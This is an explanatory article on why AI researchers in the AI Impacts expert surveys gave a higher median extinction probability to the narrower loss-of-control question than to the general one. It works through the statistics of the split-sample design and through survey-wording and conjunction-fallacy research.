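# Why a narrower extinction question can get a higher median probability than a broader one in expert surveys

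## What did the survey ask, and why does the result look wrong?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring survey that asks researchers who publish on artificial intelligence to estimate how quickly the field will advance and what the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research organization, runs the survey, and Katja Grace has led all four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 wave was the first with questions specifically about human extinction. One random group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%. A second random group estimated the probability that human inability to control future AI systems will cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

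This looks wrong because a catastrophe that AI causes through loss of human control is still a catastrophe that AI causes. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it, yet it got the higher median. Such a result is a *reversal*. The reversal recurred in 2023, when AI Impacts asked both questions again and got the same medians as before.

### Who answered

For the 2022 wave of its survey, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. A random half of these researchers were assigned to another team's survey. AI Impacts emailed everyone in the other half whose address it could find, about 4,271 people, and received 738 responses between June 12 and August 3, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

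The 2023 wave was much larger. AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), offered participants $50, and sent invitations to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

With rates like these, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that the difference is probably small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median, over the extinction questions taken together, as everyone else. Any difference matters little for the reversal, because people decided to take part before they were randomly assigned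 an extinction question. An unusually worried or relaxed pool of respondents should therefore push both medians in the same direction.

Each respondent got a random selection of the questions because the full questionnaire is far too long for one person. The 2022 version fills 42 printed pages, and AI Impacts told respondents to expect about 15 minutes. (People who had taken an earlier survey got their old questions again, but the extinction questions were new in 2022, so this exception didn't apply to them.) Nobody saw more than one version of the extinction question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 wave, reports that in 2022, 149 people answered the broader version and 162 the narrower one, so the two medians are based on 311 of the 738 respondents.

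AI Impacts gives random subsets of respondents different versions of a question, partly to find out how much the answers depend on wording. This is called a *split-sample design*.

### The four questions

Each of the three extinction questions begins "What probability do you put on", followed by a cause and the words "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the parts that vary, with differences from the general question in bold.

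| Short name | Cause | Time limit | In the survey since |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | "future AI advances" | none | 2022 |
| Control question | **"human inability to control future advanced AI systems"** | none | 2022 |
| 100-year question | "future AI advances" | **"within the next 100 years"** | 2023 |

The older *five-outcome question* dates from 2016. It asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asks how good or bad respondents expect the "overall impact" on humanity to be in the long term. Respondents divide 100% among five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are "on balance good", "on balance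 bad" and a roughly neutral option. The median for "extremely bad" was also 5% in 2022.

### Reading the numbers

The probabilities in these answers are *degrees of belief*, because there are no past cases of AI ending humanity from which to calculate a rate. A respondent who writes 5% is about as confident that the catastrophe will happen as that they would draw the only red ball from a bag of twenty. Two people can hold different degrees of belief without either making an arithmetic mistake, but under probability theory each person's own beliefs must be consistent with one another.

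The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The *mean* is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 15.4%, because the 60% answer raises the mean without changing the median. The survey answers have a similar distribution. In 2022 the mean was 15.7% on the general question, about three times the median, and 20.5% on the narrower control question. The control question also had the higher median.

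The medians of 5% and 10% come from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the answers have since changed. Respondents to the fourth wave answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. It also gave a mean of 18.2% for all three versions combined. That pooled figure doesn't show whether the reversal persisted, because it mixes the control question, which had the highest mean in 2023, with the 100-year question, which had the lowest.

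### The subset rule

Suppose someone pictures 100 equally likely futures. In 8 of them, AI causes human extinction or a comparable disempowerment. In 6 of those 8, this happens because people cannot control the systems. In the other 2, the systems do what their operators want, and the operators want something terrible. This person should answer 8% to the general question and 6% to the control question. Other people will have different counts, but their control answer should never be higher than their general answer. For example, a control answer of 10% requires 10 futures with a catastrophe through loss of control, and all 10 also count toward the general answer, so that answer must be at least 10%.

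Stated generally, if every case of event C is also a case of event E, then C cannot be more probable than E. This is the *subset rule*. With E for the event in the general question and C for the event in the control question, the algebra takes one line:

P(E) = P(C) + P(E without C)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(C) is at most P(E). They are equal for someone who thinks loss of control is the only way AI could bring about such an end.

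The rule also applies to the 100-year question, since a catastrophe within the next 100 years is a catastrophe at some time. The 2023 answers are consistent with it, because the median was 5%, the same as on the general question. The rule doesn't apply between the control question and the 100-year question, because neither event contains the other. Loss of control over AI could cause a catastrophe in 2300, and someone could cause one in 2060 by misusing an AI that people still control.

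AI Impacts itself relies on the subset rule when it combines the three versions. It reasons that if some respondents put the risk at 5% or more at any time, others at 5% or more within a century, and others at 5% or more from a more specific cause, then the group as a whole thinks the overall risk is at least 5%. This is a reasonable way to get a floor of 5%. But applying the same step to the control answers alone raises the floor to 10%, twice the median answer when respondents were asked about the overall risk directly.

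### Where the narrowing lies

The two questions describe the outcome in identical words, and the narrower one restricts only the cause. A short summary can easily hide this. Grace (2022) gives both wordings in footnotes to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, but summarizes the questions as the probability of "x-risk from humans failing to control AI" and of "human extinction from AI in general". X-risk, short for existential risk, usually covers more than extinction. Before checking the exact wording, the first reader to comment on the post therefore found the medians unsurprising, since a broader outcome should get a higher probability. The identical wording of the outcome rules out that explanation.

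Both questions ask about an outcome broader than extinction. AI Impacts wanted to include futures in which humanity has effectively ended though some people are still alive, and it concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind. So "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" misstates what the general question asked. But the control question has the same ambiguity, so the ambiguity cannot by itself explain why one median is higher than the other.

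The five-outcome question does cover a broader outcome than the extinction questions. Extinction is only an example of "extremely bad" there, and a respondent might reasonably also count a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a ruinous war. Unlike the extinction questions, it is also conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. Grace added the two extinction questions in 2022 because the levels of badness in the five-outcome question had come to seem ambiguous.

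### What the survey's authors made of it

AI Impacts noted the reversal on its results page, which went up the day the survey closed. It pointed out that the control question is more specific and "thus necessarily less probable", and offered two possible explanations. The first was noise, since different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions and their answers didn't have to be consistent. The second was the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental model or story. Most people know the story of humans losing control of powerful machines, which could make that outcome seem more probable than one described only as the result of "future AI advances".

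A day later Grace called the higher control median weird and suggested that it might come merely from different people having answered, with a median "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%". There would be such a divide if people answer in round numbers, so that many answers fall at 5% and at 10% but few in between. Among 149 people, the median is the 75th answer in order. If, hypothetically, 75 of them answered 5% or less and 74 answered 10% or more, the median would be 5%, and one person moving from 5% to 10% would double it. A jump from 5% to 10% can therefore greatly exaggerate how much two groups differ. One such change would barely affect the mean, however, and the two means in 2022 were also almost 5 percentage points apart, in the same direction. Grace thought the more interesting finding was that both medians were so high.

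Neither explanation came with a test. Different groups, of 149 and 162 people, answered the two questions, so no single respondent broke the subset rule, and it is not obvious in what sense the groups can contradict each other. Chance may have put more worried people in the group asked the control question, though something similar would have had to happen in 2023. If chance is not enough to explain the result, the wording must have raised the answers, and representativeness is only one possible reason. Naming a cause may bring to mind possibilities that a general phrase does not. Respondents may not have read the control question as part of the general one, or random error in their judgments may have raised the answers to one question more than the answers to the other. It also matters whether surveys with different questions and respondents find reversals too, or whether this one is specific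 to these two wordings. Anyone who wants to quote a single figure for what AI researchers believed in 2022 or 2023 has to choose between 5% and 10%, or find a better way to ask.

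## Can answers from different people contradict each other?

AI Impacts correctly wrote that there was "no logical requirement" for answers from different random subsets of respondents to cohere. If Ana answers 5% to the general question and Ben answers 10% to the control question, neither has made a mistake, since Ben might well answer 30% to the general question. The same is true of larger groups. If everyone who answered the general question were an optimist and everyone who answered the control question were a pessimist, the control question could get the higher median even if every respondent obeyed the subset rule.

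But such groups are very unlikely under random assignment. AI Impacts defends giving each question to only some respondents by saying that the people who answer any one question are an unbiased sample of everyone who took the survey. The two medians therefore estimate the views of the same population, whose members can contradict themselves.

### Two answers for every person

Suppose each respondent has two *potential answers*: the number they would write if they saw only the general question, and the number they would write if they saw only the control question. The survey records just one of them. Statisticians treat drug trials the same way, since each patient would have one outcome with the drug and another without it, but only one can be observed. Because the questions were assigned at random, the answers to the general question are a random sample of the answers all respondents would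 have given to it, including those who never saw it. The same is true of the control question.

Suppose nobody's control answer is higher than their general answer. Then everyone whose control answer is at least 10% also has a general answer of at least 10%, so the share of people at or above 10% cannot be larger for the control question. The same is true at any other threshold. If the whole population's control answers and general answers were each sorted from lowest to highest, no control answer would be higher than the general answer at the same position. This includes the middle position, so the control median could not be higher than the general median.

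Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance. If the control question's median is higher in the population, and not just in the samples, then at least some people would break the subset rule by giving the narrower question a higher probability than the broader one.

### How many people would break the rule?

In 2023, 51% of the answers to the control question were 10% or higher, against 47% of the answers to the general question. If these shares held exactly in a population of 100 people, 51 would have a control answer of at least 10%, but only 47 would have a general answer that high. At least 4 of the 51 would therefore have a general answer below 10%, which would break the rule.

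The same reasoning works for any threshold t:

share of people who would break the rule ≥ P(control answer ≥ t) − P(general answer ≥ t)

Here P is the share of people whose answer is t or higher. The result of about 4 in 100 doesn't account for sampling error, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from 3 to 5 in 100.

It is also a floor, and the true number could be far higher. Many different populations would produce the same two shares. Here are two of them, each with 100 people:

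| Potential answers | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at least 10% | 47 | 27 |
| General below 10%, control at least 10% | 4 | 24 |
| General at least 10%, control below 10% | 0 | 20 |
| Both below 10% | 49 | 29 |

In both populations, 47 people give at least 10% to the general question and 51 to the control question. But in population B at least 24 people break the rule, and 20 others offset most of them in the totals by crossing the threshold in the opposite direction, as the rule permits. The number in that row could be as high as 51. The comparison also misses anyone who breaks the rule without crossing the threshold, for example by answering 2% to the general question and 5% to the control question, or 20% and 50%. Trying other thresholds can identify some of these people. In real samples, though, chance is most likely to have inflated the difference at the threshold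 where it is largest.

The 2022 means were 4.8 percentage points apart, which implies a similar minimum. In a population of 100, one person can add at most 1 point to this difference, by answering 0% to the general question and 100% to the control question. So at least 5 people would have to break the rule, and 5 would be enough only if nearly all of them gave answers that extreme. If their control answers were on average 20 points higher than their general answers, at least 24 people would have to break it.

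For the same reason, a result that fits the rule does not show that each person's answers follow it. The general question and the 100-year question had the same median, but some people might still have given the 100-year question the higher probability if enough others gave it the lower one.

The calculation can't identify which individuals would contradict themselves. A researcher who answered 60% to the control question might have answered either 80% or 10% to the general one. Repeating the calculation within a subgroup, such as people who have thought a lot about the subject, would give a floor for that subgroup but still wouldn't identify the individuals.

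The argument depends on the groups staying comparable after random assignment. If unworried people skipped the control question more often than the general one, the control answers would come out higher without anyone breaking the rule. According to AI Impacts, at least 95% of respondents in 2023 answered one of the extinction questions, but the remaining few percent could matter when the difference is only 4 points. However, only people who saw their version and then skipped it could cause this problem, because those who left the survey earlier can't have been reacting to the question's wording.

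### "Forbid" and "allow"

Researchers compared groups this way long before there were surveys about AI. By 2010, they had been running experiments on question wording for about 100 years, according to Krosnick's *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*. Pollsters call them split-ballot experiments. In the best-known one, which Donald Rugg published in 1941, half the sample said whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half said whether it should "forbid" them. According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. By the formula above, at least 21 in 100 Americans would neither have allowed the speeches nor forbidden them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the same two words in the 1970s and reported the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

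It is less clear whether those 21 people contradict themselves. Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to the passage in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. That would mean the same people judge the same policy differently when one word reminds them of a drawback. Frankovic offers two other explanations. To "allow" something may suggest approving of it, in which case a person can consistently decline both to allow a speech and to forbid it. And people without strong opinions may say no to whatever the interviewer proposes. So the formula gives the minimum number of people whose answers don't fit the researcher's logical relation, but it can't show whether the respondents had that relation in mind. Similarly, the subset rule applies to the extinction questions only if people read one event as part of the other.

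The size of such effects varies a lot. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. When the same survey tested the wording on a speech by an admitted communist, the shares were 34% and 35%. Frankovic calls double-digit differences the exception. Wording effects can also persist for years. Schuman and Scott (1988) reported in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* that two other effects from 1974 generally appeared again in 1982. So a wording effect of a few points between the extinction questions, in the same direction in two waves, would not be unusual.

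### Would anyone defend both answers?

Even if chance played no part, a split-sample design could not show that anyone would keep the contradiction after noticing it. Testing that requires a *within-person design*, in which the same people answer both versions.

Showing each person one option can give the opposite result from showing each person both. In the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018) describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee with dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, of which 7 were good and 9 were broken. People who saw only one set were willing to pay an average of $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger one. People who saw both were consistently willing to pay more for the larger one.

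Researchers who saw both extinction questions might correct themselves just as easily, but they might also fail to notice how the questions are related. In another experiment that Kahneman describes, people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. A substantial majority preferred to repeat the longer episode. They had experienced both but hadn't recognized that the longer one included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

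The split-sample design also doesn't show which answer people would change. Someone who would answer 5% to the general question and 10% to the control question could remove the inconsistency by raising the first answer or lowering the second. So a reversal can show that two published medians don't fit together, but not which is closer to what people would believe after thinking about it.

### Which design is the fairer test?

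Psychologists disagree about which of these designs is the better test of whether people are rational. Kahneman and Frederick (2012) make the case for separate groups in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first published in 2002, and Kahneman restates it in the lecture. They argue that an intuitive answer comes to mind first, quickly and without effort, and that slower reasoning corrects it only if something reminds people of the relevant rule. Seeing two similar questions side by side is a strong reminder. A within-person design would then mostly measure whether people can apply the rule once reminded, and finding out what they do unprompted requires asking each person only one question. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) had already warned, in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, that hints can create an intuition in the course of testing it.

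Research on probability has reached different conclusions depending on how the experiment was designed. When separate groups receive different *base rates* (how common something is in general), their probability judgments hardly differ, which suggests that people ignore base rates. When the same people see several base rates, their judgments change substantially. Kahneman would say that people know base rates matter but don't think of it until the experiment draws attention to them.

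Within-person designs may be less transparent to participants than this argument assumes, however. In *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* (Lambdin and Shaffer, 2009), 89 students answered both versions of three classic experiments in random order. For all three, comparing only the first answers, which came from separate groups, led to the same conclusion as the full data. One experiment offered a choice between two lotteries, one of which was better in every respect. When the layout made this plain, 96% of the students chose the better lottery. When the description hid the advantage by merging some of the outcomes, only 33% did (39% among those who saw that version first). Another 72 students tried to guess what each experiment was testing. Even with lenient marking, only 3% succeeded for the lotteries, and no more than 32% for either of the others. But none of the three experiments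 asked for the probability of an event and of a part of that event, and students who miss a well-hidden relation might still see an obvious one. How easily participants can tell what a within-person design is testing probably depends on how similar the two questions are and how far apart they appear.

Using separate groups also creates a problem, because a person who sees only one condition still answers in the context that condition provides, as Greenwald pointed out in *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976). In a 1999 study by Michael Birnbaum, one group rated how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and another group rated 221. On average, 9 got the higher rating, though presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 is larger than 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 makes people think of one-digit numbers, among which it is large, while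 221 makes them think of three-digit numbers, among which it is small. If each group supplies its own standard of comparison, the order of the two ratings may be meaningless.

This particular result turned out to have a simpler cause. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) reproduced it on the original scale, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But more than half of the people who rated 9 gave it a rating of 9, apparently because they compared it with the numbers on the scale, and nobody could do the same with 221. On a slider without numbers, 221 got the higher rating, and on a scale from 1 to 1,000 its rating was much higher. The general warning still applies, because the paper also reports cases that the scale can't explain. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009, and −2 as larger than 2. The leading zeros suggest a comparison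 with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign suggests a comparison with negative numbers, among which −2 is near the top.

Birnbaum's objection removes the contradiction between ratings of 9 and 221, but not between the extinction probabilities. "Large" has no meaning without a standard, so one person can call 9 large and 221 small and defend both ratings after seeing them together. Probabilities have a fixed scale, from 0% for something that cannot happen to 100% for something that is certain, whatever the event. A person who means their answers as probabilities, and who reads the control question as part of the general one, therefore can't defend answering 10% to the control question and 5% to the general one.

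The contradiction could arise because the two questions bring different things to mind. "Future AI advances" may make people think of all the ordinary things AI will do, which makes extinction seem remote, while "human inability to control" AI may make them think of failures that could more plausibly lead to extinction. Although the probability scale is fixed at 0% and 100%, these associations can still affect which number people choose in between. AI Impacts cites a 2023 result by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts cautions that it knows of only one such finding. Some respondents may also not be using the scale for probabilities. Someone who writes 5% to mean "unlikely" and 10% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying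 about" is giving a rating in percentages, so Birnbaum's objection applies in full.

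## Could the gap be chance?

Statisticians call a chance difference between randomly assigned groups *sampling error*. Its likely size depends on how many people answered and how much their answers vary. Grace and colleagues published both figures for every version of the extinction question.

| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
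| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | – |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 41% |

The *standard deviation* measures how widely the answers spread around their mean. Here it is always larger than the mean, because most answers are low and a minority are very high. The group sizes differ in 2023 because AI Impacts gave the general question to about half the respondents and each of the other two versions to about a quarter.

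### Why the medians exaggerate the gap

If answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, 51.4% of respondents to the control question (340 of 661) answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of the 1,321 respondents to the general question. If ten of those 340 had answered 5% instead, the control question's median would have dropped below 10%. On the general question, about 40 respondents would have had to raise their answers to 10% to double the median.

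(In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe these as the shares who answered "greater than 10%", while the caption of their chart has "10% or higher". The caption must be right about the control question. If more than half had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.)

The published figures suggest that answers cluster at certain values. AI Impacts considered what would happen if the least worried respondents had dropped out or skipped the question, so that the true median was at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. With all three versions combined, the answer at that position was still 5%. Another clue is that, in both years, the 25th and 75th percentile answers were 19 points apart for the general question and 29 points apart for the control question. Answers of 1% and 20% would fit the general question, and answers of 1% and 30% would fit the control question.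 If those are the right numbers, the two questions differed more among the most worried quarter of respondents than around the middle.

Medians can also be equal when the answers differ. The share of respondents answering at least 10% was about six percentage points lower for the 100-year question than for the general question. That difference is larger than the one that doubled the median, yet both medians were 5%. On the five-outcome question, the share giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

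This makes the repeated medians weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the wording had no effect, and 48.5% of researchers (the share in the two 2023 groups combined) would answer 10% or more to either question. With groups of the 2023 sizes, the control median would still be at least 10% and the general median below 10% about one time in five. The chance is about the same for the smaller groups of 2022, so the pattern would appear in both years about one time in 25, which is unusual but far from impossible. Comparing the means is a better test because they depend on the size of every answer.

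### Testing the means

Grace and colleagues report no significance test between the extinction questions, but the summary figures in the table are enough to calculate an approximate one. The first step is the *standard error* of each mean, which is roughly how far the mean of a random sample typically falls from the mean that the whole population would give:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of answers)

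For 2022 this gives 22.1 ÷ √149 = 1.81 points for the general question and 26.2 ÷ √162 = 2.06 points for the control question. The standard error of the difference between two independent means is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.81² + 2.06²) = 2.74

The observed difference was 20.5 − 15.7 = 4.8 points. Dividing it by the standard error, 2.74, gives a ratio called *z*, which is 1.75 here. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in about 8% of surveys. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%, which requires a *z* of about 1.96.

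For 2023, the standard errors are 23 ÷ √1,321 = 0.63 and 26 ÷ √661 = 1.01, and the standard error of the difference is 1.19. The gap had shrunk to 3.2 points, but z rose to 2.7 because the groups were much larger.

The usual way to combine the two years is to weight each difference by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that the more precise estimate counts for more. The 2023 survey then gets about 84% of the weight, and the combined difference is 3.5 points.

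| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | z | 95% confidence interval | Gap this wide by chance, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means, 2022 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.75 | −0.6 to 10.2 | 8% |
| Means, 2023 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 to 5.5 | 0.7% |
| Means, both years | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 0.2% |
| Share answering 10% or more, 2023 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.3 to 9.1 | 6% |

The last column shows how often chance would produce such a gap if the wording had no effect, which is not the same as the probability that chance explains the gap.

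In 2022, chance was a plausible explanation. The subset rule forbids a gap in only one direction, so counting only gaps in that direction would be reasonable and would cut the figure from 8% to 4%. But people looked at this comparison because the result was odd, and a questionnaire with so many randomly assigned versions allows many comparisons that could look odd by chance, so one such result at the 4% level would not be remarkable.

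The 2023 survey was a much better test because there was already a fixed prediction that the control question would get the higher answers again. If the 2022 gap had been pure luck, the 2023 gap would have been equally likely to go either way, and a gap of at least 3.2 points in the predicted direction would occur only about 4 times in 1,000. The 2023 figure is probably also the better estimate of the effect's size, since results noticed because they are surprising are often overestimates.

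These tests also understate the evidence against chance, because they assume that the two questions would get equal answers if everyone followed the subset rule. That is true only if nobody sees any other way for AI to cause such a catastrophe. If respondents instead attributed three quarters of the total risk to loss of control, the control mean in 2023 should have been about 12%. The actual mean was 19.4%, about six standard errors higher. Nobody knows the right fraction, but any fraction below one makes chance a worse explanation than the table suggests.

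### Testing the shares and the medians

The difference in the share of people answering 10% or more gives weaker evidence than the difference in means. Its z of 1.8 is below the conventional threshold. The published 47% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 46.5% to 47.5%, which puts z between about 1.6 and 2.1. Someone who looked only at these shares could reasonably say that chance might explain the gap, even in 2023.

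The two tests don't conflict. A count of people who answered 10% or more doesn't distinguish an answer of 10% from one of 90%, so it can't show differences among the more worried respondents. If the highest quarter of answers started at 30% for the control question and at 20% for the general question, as the published spreads suggest, much of the difference in means would come from those answers.

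The usual confidence interval for a median is based on the order of the answers. Each randomly chosen respondent is about as likely to be below the population's median as above it, so among n respondents, the number below it varies like the number of heads in n coin tosses. When the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the limits of a 95% interval are about 0.98 × √n places on either side of the middle.

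For the general question in 2023, the interval runs from the 625th to the 697th of the 1,321 answers. Answers of 10% or more began at about the 701st place, so the interval ended roughly four places short of 10%. However, the 47% share of answers at 10% or more is rounded, so the upper limit could fall on either side. For the control question, the interval runs from the 306th to the 356th of the 661 answers. Answers of 10% or more began at the 322nd place, so this interval started below 10%, and it started at 5% if few people chose a number between 5% and 10%. The control median of 10% was therefore just outside the general question's interval or at its edge, while the general median of 5% was probably inside the control question's interval.

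In 2022 the limits were much farther apart relative to the size of the groups. They were the 63rd and 87th of 149 answers for one question, and the 69th and 94th of 162 for the other. If the shares answering 10% or more were similar to those in 2023, answers of 10% or more began at about the 80th place for both questions. Both intervals would then have included 5% and 10%, so that year's medians could not have distinguished the two questions.

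Intervals that touch or overlap don't show that two groups are the same, however. The 95% intervals for the 2023 means also touch, at about 15.0% to 17.4% for the general question and 17.4% to 21.4% for the control question, yet the means differ by 2.7 standard errors. Intervals overlap when one unusually low estimate and one unusually high estimate could together explain the difference, but both errors happening together is less likely than either alone.

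### How far to trust these calculations

Rounding has little effect on the comparison of means. If the 2023 standard deviations of 23 and 26 are rounded to whole numbers, z could be between about 2.5 and 2.8.

Skewed answers are a more serious concern, because a few people can change a mean a lot. In 2022, eight respondents answering close to 100% instead of close to 0% could have created the whole 4.8-point difference. In 2023, it would have taken about 21. The standard errors already allow for this, since very high answers also increase the standard deviation. The test assumes that means vary from survey to survey in a roughly bell-shaped pattern, which is close to true for groups of 149 or more when every answer is between 0% and 100%.

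Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found similar skew when he reanalyzed the 2023 answers about timing. For example, among respondents who gave the probability that machines could do every occupation within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12.3%. He considers the mean a reasonable way to combine such answers but uses the median, with very low confidence that this is an improvement. That choice concerns how best to represent one group's answers. To check whether two groups differ, it helps to compare both their medians and their means.

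Nobody planned these tests before the data came in. Grace and colleagues preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, publishing their plans in advance, but that doesn't cover tests chosen after seeing the summary table. An analyst could compare means, medians or shares between any two of the three versions. A simple correction for the three possible pairs multiplies the 0.7% for the 2023 means by three, to about 2%. The difference is still statistically significant after that correction, but it might not be after a much stricter one.

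How likely the gap is to be chance also depends on how plausible a wording effect was to begin with. In the same survey, some wording changes affected answers and others had no detectable effect. Grace and colleagues compared two definitions of AI safety research, one of which included an extra example about bias in AI models, and found no significant difference in how strongly respondents wanted society to prioritize it. But wording had a very large effect on the timing questions. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. An effect of three or four points on a question about extinction would be modest for this survey.

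The combined z of 3.2 treats the two surveys as independent, but some people probably took part in both. This would matter little if AI Impacts assigned the versions afresh in 2023, because a worried person who got the control question in 2022 would have been no more likely to get it again. If returning respondents got the same version twice, some of the chance imbalance between the 2022 groups would have carried over. But only 311 people answered either question in 2022, against 1,982 in 2023, so even if all of them had returned, they would have made up less than a sixth of the 2023 groups. The 2023 result also holds without the combined figure.

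AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so more exact tests are possible. An analyst could shuffle the labels "general" and "control" among the answers thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones did. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. An analyst could also check whether the two groups already differed before they saw the extinction question. Nearly everyone answered the five-outcome question first, so the version of the extinction question they received could not have affected that answer. If the control group had already given higher probabilities to "extremely bad" outcomes, random assignment had put more worried people in that group. If it hadn't, the wording becomes a still more likely explanation.

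### The 2024 answers

In the 2024 figures that Portfolio reported, the general question's median had doubled since 2023, to 10%, while its mean had risen by only 2.1 points, to 18.3%. The same kind of jump separated the two questions in earlier years. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more, so an increase of a little over three points in that share was enough to move the median to 10%. The medians would show a reversal in 2024 only if the control question's median were above 10%.

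The combined mean of 18.2% for all three versions is compatible with a reversal in the means or with none. If AI Impacts again gave the general question to half of the respondents, the other two versions must have averaged about 18.1%. In 2023 the control mean was 5 points higher than the 100-year mean. The same gap in 2024 would put them at about 20.6% and 15.6%, with the control question again above the general question, by about 2 points. But both means could also have been close to 18%, with little or no reversal.

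## Why can a more detailed event seem more likely?

If the wording raised the answers to the control question, one possible reason, suggested by AI Impacts, is the representativeness heuristic. This is the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's idea that people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a story. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) presents their main evidence that a good fit can make a narrower event seem more probable than a broader one that includes it. The paper covers dozens of problems and more than 3,000 participants.

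### Fit and probability

Judging probability by fit often works, because typical things tend to be common. But Tversky and Kahneman found cases where the better fit is less common. They asked 105 people whether it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. In another group of 102, 83% said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. So people can distinguish fit from frequency when a question is clearly about one or the other. Questions about probability are harder, and people may answer them by judging fit instead. Adding a detail can make an event fit better, even though it can never make the event more probable.

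In the paper's best-known problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including one that she is a bank teller and one that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Yet 89% of 88 students with no background in statistics ranked the second statement as more probable. Judging "A and B" more probable than A, or than B, is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

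Another 86 students saw a list with either the feminist bank teller or the bank teller, but not both. On average, they ranked the feminist bank teller 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The students who saw both statements had exactly the same averages, so seeing the two together didn't reduce the error.

Training helped only when the comparison was hard to miss. Among 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, 85% committed the fallacy, and the average ranks from separate groups were 3.1 and 4.3. But when 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated only the two critical statements, 36% committed it, compared with 82% of 119 untrained students. Machine learning researchers presumably know the subset rule too, but they can't apply it if they see only one extinction question.

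Tversky and Kahneman use "fallacy" only when the same person compares both events. They use "conjunction errors" when separate groups judge the events, as in the survey.

### Detail that fits and detail that explains

The effect depends on Linda's description. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than "bank teller". Feminism matches the description but doesn't explain why someone would work in a bank.

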